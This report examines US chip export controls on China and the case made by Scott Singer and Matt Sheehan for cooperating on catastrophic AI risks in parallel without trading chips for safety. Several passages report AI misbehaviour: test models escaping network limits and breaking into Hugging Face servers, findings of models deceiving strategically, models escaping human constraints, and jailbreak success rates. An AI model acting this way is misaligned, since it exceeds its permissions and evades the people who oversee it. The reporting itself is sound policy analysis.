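# Keeping chip controls while cooperating with China on catastrophic AI risks: the case made by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan

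## Chip controls and AI talks between the United States and China since 2022

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep China from getting the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Over the same period, the two governments have tried, on and off, to talk about the dangers of AI. American specialists on China disagree about whether the United States can do both. China hawks hold that Chinese officials use safety talks to seek access to chips, so the two issues will not stay separate.

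Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, believe the United States can keep its chip controls while cooperating with China on catastrophic AI risks. These are risks of mass harm from AI that could cross borders, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over a model. Singer is a fellow at Carnegie and co-directs its China AI Initiative. He also convenes Track II dialogues, which are talks between American and Chinese experts who do not represent their governments. Sheehan studies China's AI policy and how Chinese officials, companies and scholars shape it. Carnegie takes no institutional position, so the views are Singer and Sheehan's own.

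### How the controls work

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical parameters using enormous quantities of text and other data. Producing one answer with the finished model takes far less arithmetic than training it, but a popular service has to answer millions of people. Both tasks consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that made the American company Nvidia rich, do thousands of these multiplications at once. Developers connect many thousands of GPUs, so the speed of a chip's memory and of its links to other chips matters as well as the speed of its arithmetic. The industry calls the resulting computing power "compute".

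Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Chinese factories cannot easily make up the difference. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and wants much tighter chip controls.

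The controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president regulate exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. Its Commerce Control List covers goods and technologies that need a license for certain destinations. Its Entity List names foreign companies and people, and anyone shipping controlled goods to them needs a license. Sellers apply to BIS, which decides with other agencies whether to grant the license.

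An applicant's chance of getting an export license depends heavily on the standard officials apply. They nearly always refuse under a "presumption of denial", but an applicant has a real chance under "case-by-case" review. Some lawyers describe the presumption of denial as effectively a ban.

American rules also cover foreign-made products with more than a small share of American content and, under the foreign direct product rule, some products that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS used that rule to stop chipmakers anywhere from using American tools to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei without a license.

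### From the first rules to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. The bureau said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that the controls were meant to limit China's ability to buy or make high-end chips with military applications. Chris Miller, who wrote the book *Chip War*, thinks the real reason was AI. By his account, cited in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), the National Security Council had concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

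What followed was a chase between regulator and seller, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces chip by chip. The 2022 rules caught Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made two versions for China, the A800 and H800, and cut the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to get under the limit. (The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.)

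In 2023 BIS switched to measures that are harder to design around. One is total processing performance, which multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The other is performance density, roughly that figure divided by the chip's area. These measures brought both Chinese versions under the controls. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had fewer processing cores but fast memory, which made it better suited to running models than to training them.

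In 2024 BIS tightened its controls on the chip supply chain. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List.

Buyers have found several ways around these controls. Some stockpile before a rule takes effect, and BIS gives them time by writing its rules slowly and rather publicly. Some buy through companies that BIS has not listed. Others smuggle chips through a middleman, who buys them for a country where the sale is legal and sends them on to China.

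Chinese companies can also get around the controls without smuggling. A company barred from buying an Nvidia chip can rent time on one in a data center in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The Biden administration tried to stop this in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips with three tiers of countries and restricted Chinese access to other people's data centers. The Trump administration repealed the rule in May 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not address remote access again until its interim final rule of November 16, 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

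The Trump administration also began to bargain over the controls. In 2025 BIS began requiring a license for the H20. In July it dropped its license requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. In August it approved sales of the H20 on the condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials objected that earlier administrations had refused to bargain over national security controls in this way.

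The largest loosening came on December 8, 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a 25% cut for the US government. The same day, US authorities unsealed a smuggling investigation in which they had seized $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*.

The terms appeared in January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule moves chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their total processing performance is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify a good deal:

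- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders because of the sale.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will come to no more than half of what US customers receive.
- The Chinese buyer will screen its own customers, so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment, if only by sampling.

That last condition lets the administration collect the 25% as a tariff on imports, due when the chips arrive from factories in Taiwan for their test. It uses a tariff because the 2018 act forbids BIS to charge fees in connection with licenses and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the legality of this arrangement debatable.

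Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts" and said the US was giving away its advantage. According to Brookings, no chips had shipped by late February 2026 because American security reviews were still under way and China, which wants its own chip industry to grow, had not finished its import rules.

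### How far Chinese models trail

Leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights (the trained parameters). The strongest American models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the developer's service. Most published estimates of the gap between the two countries compare the best open-weight model, usually Chinese, with the best closed model, usually American.

The shortest recent estimate of how far open models trail closed ones comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days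 earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368.

Epoch AI's estimate of open models' lag in hacking skills is about twice as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a version of Epoch's capabilities index made up of cybersecurity tests. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that this put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March (157) and GPT-5.5 of April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. They added that some scores come from only a few tests.

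So part of the disagreement is about what to test. Epoch AI's general index showed an average lag of only four months in the first part of 2026. Different testers can also rate the same model differently. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on the institute's cyber tests, V4 Pro and an earlier GLM model matched closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

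The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The most likely explanation is that developers tune their models to the public tests, on purpose or not. If so, the private figure is the better measure of the gap.

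The measured lag also depends on the date of the count. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later, though the model had not changed. A small gap in scores can still mean a lag of months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the difference in performance had shrunk to around 3%. On Raschka's index, the December gap was about 8%, which corresponded to three months.

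These figures cover only released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones. The late-2026 estimates range from about three months on general tests to six or seven on hacking. CAISI's estimate of eight months, which McGuire also uses, dates from the spring.

### Geneva, May 2024, and Beijing, May 2026

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts and wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese government sent foreign policy specialists who aimed to get the export controls lifted. McGuire likewise writes that the Chinese diplomats "complained about U.S. export controls on AI chips".

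According to *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* in the newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in Track II exchanges, the American side talked a good deal about misuse of AI, explicitly including misuse by China, and the Chinese side criticized American measures against its AI sector. Some on the American side complained afterwards that the Chinese delegation had not seriously engaged with the risks of frontier AI.

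These accounts rely on American recollections, and McGuire, who gave one of them, advocates tighter controls. But Singer, who draws a much more hopeful lesson from the episode, does not dispute the basic facts.

Singer judged that the meeting brought no meaningful progress, and no second round followed. A few months later, the US government gathered a network of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China. The two countries did agree in 2024 that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office in 2025, official exchanges about AI mostly concerned chips and compute, while experts kept meeting in Track II dialogues.

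Anthropic's Claude Mythos model seems to have changed the mood in the spring of 2026. It had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and the company restricted access to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that AI could help attackers hit American banks at scale. On April 24 a Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. At that summit, in mid-May, the two governments agreed to open a new official dialogue on AI, and in September they settled on the talks that the US government calls the SI Dialogue, for "super intelligence".

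## The argument for keeping chip controls and cooperating on safety

Singer and Sheehan made their case in four articles as the two governments moved toward these talks. In April 2026 Singer and the AI researcher Christina Knight wrote *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) for Foreign Affairs. Singer's article on Trump and Xi came out in May, on the eve of the Beijing summit. In July, Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, gave the approach a name, "AI safety in parallel". And in September, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, wrote in TIME that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down but they still have plenty to talk about". (Julian Gewirtz worked on China policy in the Biden administration.)

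Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. Some harms from AI cross borders, wherever the developer built the model.
2. Each government wants to prevent those harms for its own sake.
3. The two countries can share knowledge about safety without giving away much capability.
4. China will talk seriously while the chip controls stand.
5. A government that does safety work only as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

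If AI harms cross borders and both governments want to prevent them, each has a reason to talk to the other. Talking poses little risk if sharing safety knowledge does little to advance the other side's AI capabilities. If China will talk seriously while the chip controls are in place, the US doesn't need to lift them for talks to happen. Lifting them would achieve little anyway if China then did the promised safety work half-heartedly. So the US should keep the controls, talk to China, and refuse a "chips for safety" bargain, in which the US would ease the controls in exchange for China's promise of stronger safety measures.

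Singer and Sheehan argue that the controls need not get in the way of cooperation. They mostly take the controls as given rather than defend them. Someone who thought the controls were bad for American business could accept all five premises and still want the controls lifted. The dispute with China hawks is mostly about whether China will talk seriously while the controls stand.

### Harms that cross borders

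Knight and Singer imagine someone using AI to engineer a pathogen, or to attack a power grid or hospital network. The danger is the same wherever that person lives and whichever country produced the model.

Once people run one of China's open-weight models on their own machines, the developer can't watch what they do with it or switch it off. Users can also modify the model, so the developer's safeguards may not last, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

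Knight and Singer also cited US government tests in which R1-0528, a DeepSeek model from May 2025, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American ones. DeepSeek has since released V4 Pro, so these figures are out of date.

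The newer tests by Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute measured hacking skill rather than safeguards, but they also support the premise. In May, Singer named GPT-5.5 among the models that had found software flaws experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to catch up soon. By October, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had nearly matched GPT-5.5 on Epoch's hacking index. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance"), reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on part of CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. That is only one test, and GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models on Epoch's broader index.

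AI can also cause harm that no one intended. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could find and exploit security flaws. The researchers had relaxed the models' safety limits but blocked them from reaching the internet directly. The models used a flaw to get online anyway, then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, looking for material about the test. Zhong Yan (2026) described the incident for Chinese readers in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Both companies are American, but the models could have broken into a server in China in much the same way.

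So the first premise looks sound, at least for hacking. It doesn't quite follow that the two governments have to talk, since each can patch its own country's software. But Singer points out that some protections, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to be in place worldwide.

### Does Beijing want to prevent them?

Chinese regulators used to worry mainly about what they call content security, meaning keeping models from producing politically sensitive text. By August 2024, Sheehan thought AI safety was rising on Beijing's list of priorities, though it was still linked to geopolitical competition (*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, 2024). Evidence of this shift has grown since then.

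Some of the evidence of extreme AI risks comes from Chinese laboratories. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab, a major state-backed research institution, tested 18 language models in seven areas of extreme risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and warning signs that several would deceive people strategically. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to what his company had found. Singer considers this evidence a large part of why 2026 is a better time for talks than 2024.

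Chinese researchers are also writing more about frontier AI safety. The research group Concordia AI counted about 60% more Chinese papers a month on the subject in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. But Concordia found that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year.

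In September 2025 Chinese authorities added some of these worries to their AI safety governance framework, a guidance document. It now covers AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves until people can no longer control them. Although Chinese companies rely heavily on open models, the framework also warns that such models make misuse easier.

The strongest language appeared in Qiushi in November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. Qing added that these risks cross borders and that no country can handle them alone. Singer and Sheehan hold a very similar view.

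In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reported that Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative an outlet. The post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy, and notes that Qing did not call for slowing down.

Qing also criticized the United States without naming it. "Certain countries", Qing wrote, had imposed round after round of export controls, which had eroded trust between the great powers and made it hard to assess risks jointly. So the essay is good evidence that the Party is willing to discuss catastrophe in public, and some evidence that the chip controls make cooperation harder. Later that month 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System Together") recommended that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such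 as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, which are very different from testing whether models can help with biological weapons.

Chinese officials were much harsher in September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing frontier development. The Foreign Ministry called his essay "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Amodei had also asked for tighter chip controls. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that the official replies mostly attacked how he talked about China and said little about slowing down. Outside government, they found more skepticism than rejection. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in a slowdown as one response.

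Singer also suggested, in Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, that the official position might soften once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. It had shown little sign of softening by early December. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Gao did want rules to make AI systems trustworthy. Catching up may also weaken China's motive to slow down. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) cited Stanford figures that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March.

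These examples are limited evidence of state policy. A state-backed laboratory can find dangers without having the power to stop a release, and ministries may not act on a warning published in a journal. Knight and Singer concede that talk about AI risk in China is still more common than concrete policy.

China's leaders also don't seem to share the outlook of American safety researchers. Sheehan told the journalist Derek Thompson, in Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Sheehan said that American safety researchers fit each new incident into a story about machines that match or surpass humans, but that China's leaders have not been drawn to that story. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories think they can piggyback on American work on alignment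 and security. If so, the laboratories could be sincerely worried about the risks and still do very little about them.

Chinese concern about catastrophic AI risks could also fade. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a cycle in which policy moves between control and growth as leaders revise their view of China's technology and economy. But Chinese regulators already make companies register and test their models, mostly to control information. If the leadership decided to take catastrophic risks seriously, it could build on this system.

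The evidence therefore justifies talks, since both sides now identify some of the same dangers, but it does not show that Beijing would make significant sacrifices to prevent them. The same doubt applies to Washington. Anton Leicht, Singer's coauthor, noted in September that Trump had shown no interest in slowing down either.

### Why Sheehan thinks a bargain would fail

Singer and Sheehan both reject offering China chips in exchange for cooperation on AI safety, and Sheehan explains why more fully. He argues that even the best researchers don't know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful, so they have to keep looking for dangers that nobody has identified yet. A government that cooperated mainly to get chips would have little reason to look hard. Sheehan concludes that treating safety as a "half-hearted concession made to another country simply won't work".

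In the 2025 trade of chip-design software for rare earth magnets, American firms could easily see whether the magnets arrived. It would be far harder to tell whether a Chinese laboratory had thoroughly checked its newest model for signs of deception. Singer, writing with Leicht, calls the science of verifying what AI companies say they are doing "nascent".

But some safety measures don't require enthusiasm. China could promise that its developers would publish their test results, or that they would not release the weights of models above a certain level of hacking skill. Outsiders could check both promises fairly easily, and a reluctant government could keep them, just as reluctant companies follow safety rules when regulators enforce them.

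An example in Knight and Singer's own article seems to count against Sheehan's claim. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins to try to make them resistant to HIV. The Chinese government first hailed the work as a breakthrough, then punished He after scientists around the world condemned it. It later outlawed unauthorized editing of genes that parents pass on to their children and set up a national ethics committee. Outside pressure seems to have helped produce proper rules, though Knight and Singer say only that these match Western rules "at least on paper". The case doesn't test whether a bargain would work, because nobody was offering China anything in return.

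The US refused to trade chips for cooperation on safety in 2024, so Sheehan's prediction has not been tested. It is persuasive for open-ended research but much less so for specific promises that outsiders can check.

### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan proposes that each country make its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does, rather than as part of a bargain. The two countries would make most of the important decisions domestically. They would use talks to get better at making AI safe and to see what the other side is doing about it. Without that information, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume that their rival is ignoring safety to win, and will be tempted to do the same.

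The approach does not require trust. If Chinese officials told the Americans that they took some risk "very seriously" and were testing for it, the Americans should not simply believe them. Sheehan wants the talks to build "confidence", by which he means confidence that the other side understands the technology, its risks and how to reduce them, not confidence in its intentions.

Sheehan thinks this kind of understanding is hard to fake for long. He writes that in a sustained conversation, you can often tell very clearly whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. The Americans could combine that impression with an analysis of China's interests to estimate what China might do. Sheehan admits that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee acting on it. He doesn't discuss the possibility that a delegation of good scientists understands a danger perfectly well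 while companies at home ignore it.

Sheehan thinks binding agreements would be welcome but aren't necessary. He doubts that the two governments could agree on anything "with real teeth" at present, and worries that aiming too high at the start would backfire. He also thinks it matters more that each country gets better at building AI safely than that both do the same things. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons shows how the two governments can reach an understanding without trading concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government already wanted humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so they only had to negotiate when and how to say so.

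Acting in parallel works for precautions that are worth taking even if the rival does nothing, such as testing one's own models for help with pathogens. Slowing down is different, because a country that slows alone may lose its lead. Sheehan told Thompson that the US and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Acting in parallel doesn't solve that problem. Sheehan accepts that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

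Sheehan also writes that the US should leave the talks if Chinese officials are interested only in trading safety promises for looser chip controls. That condition would not be met if Chinese diplomats complained about the controls at every meeting but were also willing to discuss the risks seriously.

### Differences between the two men

Singer wants somewhat more common ground than Sheehan does. Knight and Singer hope for a shared understanding of the worst risks and for common safety baselines. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers while following the same safety standards. Sheehan is content for the two countries to take different measures.

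Singer and Sheehan also differ on what China can contribute. Knight and Singer write that China lacks the technical infrastructure to measure catastrophic risks and needs to invest in it to make cooperation worthwhile. Sheehan acknowledges that frontier safety research is newer in China, but thinks breakthroughs may come from there too. He would also like Americans to learn from how Chinese regulators register and test models, without copying their censorship.

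### Others with a similar view

Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network and the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, proposed a "competition floor" in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published in Townhall in May 2026. The US would compete as hard as it can above the floor and tighten export controls, while coordinating with China below it on the dangers of AI used as a weapon and AI that escapes human control. Beall wanted the Beijing summit to produce one sentence acknowledging the shared risk, and he wanted each side to have an official with the authority to work on it.

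Beall reaches a conclusion close to Singer's for different reasons. Singer blames the failure in Geneva on the two sides' different expectations, and thinks talks can work now because China takes extreme risks more seriously. Beall blames a lack of American leverage. On a recent trip to China, he heard advisers and laboratory directors complain about export controls, limits on remote computing and the Entity List, always in that order, before they asked to talk about managing risk. He took this as a sign that the pressure was working. His account also fits Sheehan's description of officials who dislike the controls but still want to talk.

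MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, adopt Sheehan's "parallel" approach by name. They want regular exchanges between technical experts, with export controls off the agenda and no trading of concessions. They also say the US should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI or to push China away from open models. They are a little more hopeful about trust than Sheehan and think gradual confidence-building might restore a minimum of it.

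Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, likewise wants each side to understand the other's fears well enough to avoid racing blindly, and would not trade chip access for safety promises. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that China will eventually build advanced AI, even if it stays behind the US, and therefore recommends a "dual-track strategy".

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted to go further. Before the official talks planned for September, it urged the two governments to share their worries about losing control of AI and to start discussing how to slow its development, which neither country is likely to do alone. It did not expect a treaty.

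## What the two countries would share, and through which channels

Singer and Sheehan want the two countries to exchange ways of finding and reducing dangers in AI models. Sheehan considers tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately escape its operator's control among the most valuable things to share. Singer would also start with testing. He compares it to crash-testing cars, but points out that AI tests are still immature. He adds that models, unlike cars, change after release as developers update them and users discover new abilities, so the two countries would have to keep talking.

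Singer suggests that the two countries discuss how to organize red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix its weaknesses before release. American testers might explain, for instance, how they choose a red team's members and decide that a model has failed.

He would also limit the sharing, roughly, to how each country looks for dangers, and exclude what it finds. He says neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields like biology, where the same facts can be used for medicine or weapons.

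China's main contribution, at least at first, might be its experience regulating AI. Experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards behind its system for registering and testing models. Sheehan says that regulators have used this system to require labels on AI-generated content and set strict rules for companion chatbots, and are now working on safeguards for AI agents, all without dramatically slowing innovation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. American officials were still discussing how such reporting might work.

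### Sharing safety without sharing capability

Sheehan admits that working out how to test for a capability can be close to working out how to build it. He thinks the US should share a technique if it improves safety far more than capability. For example, he thinks Americans would want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure safety so precisely.

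RAND, a research organization, is more worried about what would leak. For example, a test of hacking skill can also be used for training. If the test automatically scores each attempt to break into a system, a developer can reward the model for high scores until it becomes a better hacker. Human ratings are a standard way to train a model to behave well, but developers can also use them to make it follow Communist Party ideology.

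Of RAND's examples, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, most challenges Singer and Sheehan's case. Researchers pursue it largely to make AI safer, but a few of their discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs. Efficient designs help most where chips are scarce, so sharing this research could weaken the export controls that Singer and Sheehan would keep.

RAND also argues that sharing safety technology, the "seatbelts and brakes", could help Chinese organizations develop AI faster and more dangerously. It cites the precedent of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. The US shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. But American policymakers worried that if they shared it with Pakistan, better control over its weapons might lead the government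 to keep them closer to launch, which might raise the overall risk.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose a technique cuts the risk of each use of a model by 25%. If people then use the model a third more often, the total risk is the same as before (0.75 × 4/3 = 1), and if they use it even more, the total risk is higher than before. A technique that halved the risk per use would break even if use doubled, while one that cut it by 10% would break even if use rose by just 11%. These figures assume that an average failure does the same amount of harm as before. If an army started to trust the model with weapons, failures would do more harm, and a smaller increase in use would cancel the gain.

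Sheehan's 2% figure is about capability, so it doesn't resolve this objection. A model that people trust might attract a third more use even if it is no more capable, though a 2% gain in capability alone probably wouldn't.

The objection is strongest for techniques that make AI more reliable, since armies and power companies may hold back from using AI because it is unreliable. It is much weaker for safeguards against misuse. If a Chinese model refuses to help someone make a pathogen, that won't make more people want to make pathogens. A test that reveals a danger may lead a developer to delay a release. So the premise that the two countries can share safety work without sharing much capability looks sound for safeguards against misuse and for the general design of tests, but is doubtful for interpretability and reliability.

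RAND sees some truth in the reply that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, but says that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only about three to seven months behind on most measures. There was less left to leak, but a leak that saved China two months would have closed a larger share of the gap.

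If direct technical exchanges seem too risky, Sheehan suggests the two sides discuss broader approaches to testing instead. RAND similarly favors talking to Chinese experts but thinks it may be safer to stick to less technical subjects, such as how to manage risk, how to run a safety institute, and which capabilities should count as "red lines" that call for greater concern.

This fallback makes it harder for Americans to judge whether Chinese officials really understand a risk, because it is easier to bluff in a general conversation than in a detailed one. Making that judgment is part of why Sheehan wants the talks.

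### The official dialogue

The most sensitive exchanges would take place between the governments. The failure in Geneva in 2024 showed how much it matters who attends. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a National Security Council director for technology and a State Department envoy for emerging technology led the American side there. The Chinese Foreign Ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania. Neither the channel nor the envoy's position survived the change of administration in Washington.

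In 2026 the Americans wanted a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate, and hoped for at least one round of AI talks before Xi visited Washington in September. After many delays, AI was instead "squeezed into negotiations on trade" (*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20 and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the US kept chip controls out of the proposal.

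Chinese officials were slow to confirm a hotline. When a reporter asked on September 24 whether China had agreed to one, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun pointed to what China had already published about its trade talks with the US and suggested asking the responsible department, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026) ("Have China and the US Agreed to Set Up an Emergency Hotline on AI Safety?").

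After the summit, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. The White House called the talks the SI Dialogue and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council called them the AI Dialogue and said "in November 2026". The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI.

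In a separate account of the meeting between Trump and Xi, the Chinese government said that AI "must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the agreement has no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. She therefore treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and reduces the risk of unintended conflict. That is close to what Sheehan wanted, since he regards binding agreements as a bonus.

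Bessent described the agenda in a speech in New York on November 10, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

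Bessent's agenda, like Singer's, begins with testing. But Bessent did not say which methods the US would share or withhold, and the sentences on AI in the September statements name no agencies or technical experts. Putting a Treasury secretary in charge has advantages, because Trump listens to Bessent, who already deals regularly with He Lifeng. But their negotiations also cover tariffs and rare earths, so a trade dispute could easily disrupt the talks on AI.

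A dispute over an unrelated issue could do the same. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that China suspended talks with the US after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. ChinaTalk recommends that the two governments start with a working group on subjects where their interests mostly align, exchanging information that neither would lose much by sharing, and cooperate more closely later.

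### Track II dialogues

Sheehan would leave less sensitive subjects to Track II dialogues. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run one on AI and national security for years. Private foundations paid for it, and the experts met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part in such talks for seven years, discussed the two countries' shared concerns about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats.

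Experts can work through scenarios that officials may be reluctant to discuss. In September, members of one US–China dialogue considered what might happen if an AI system disrupted the network that controls a country's nuclear weapons, or began a military cyberattack. Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The experts urged both governments to prepare for such incidents, and their work helps inform official discussions.

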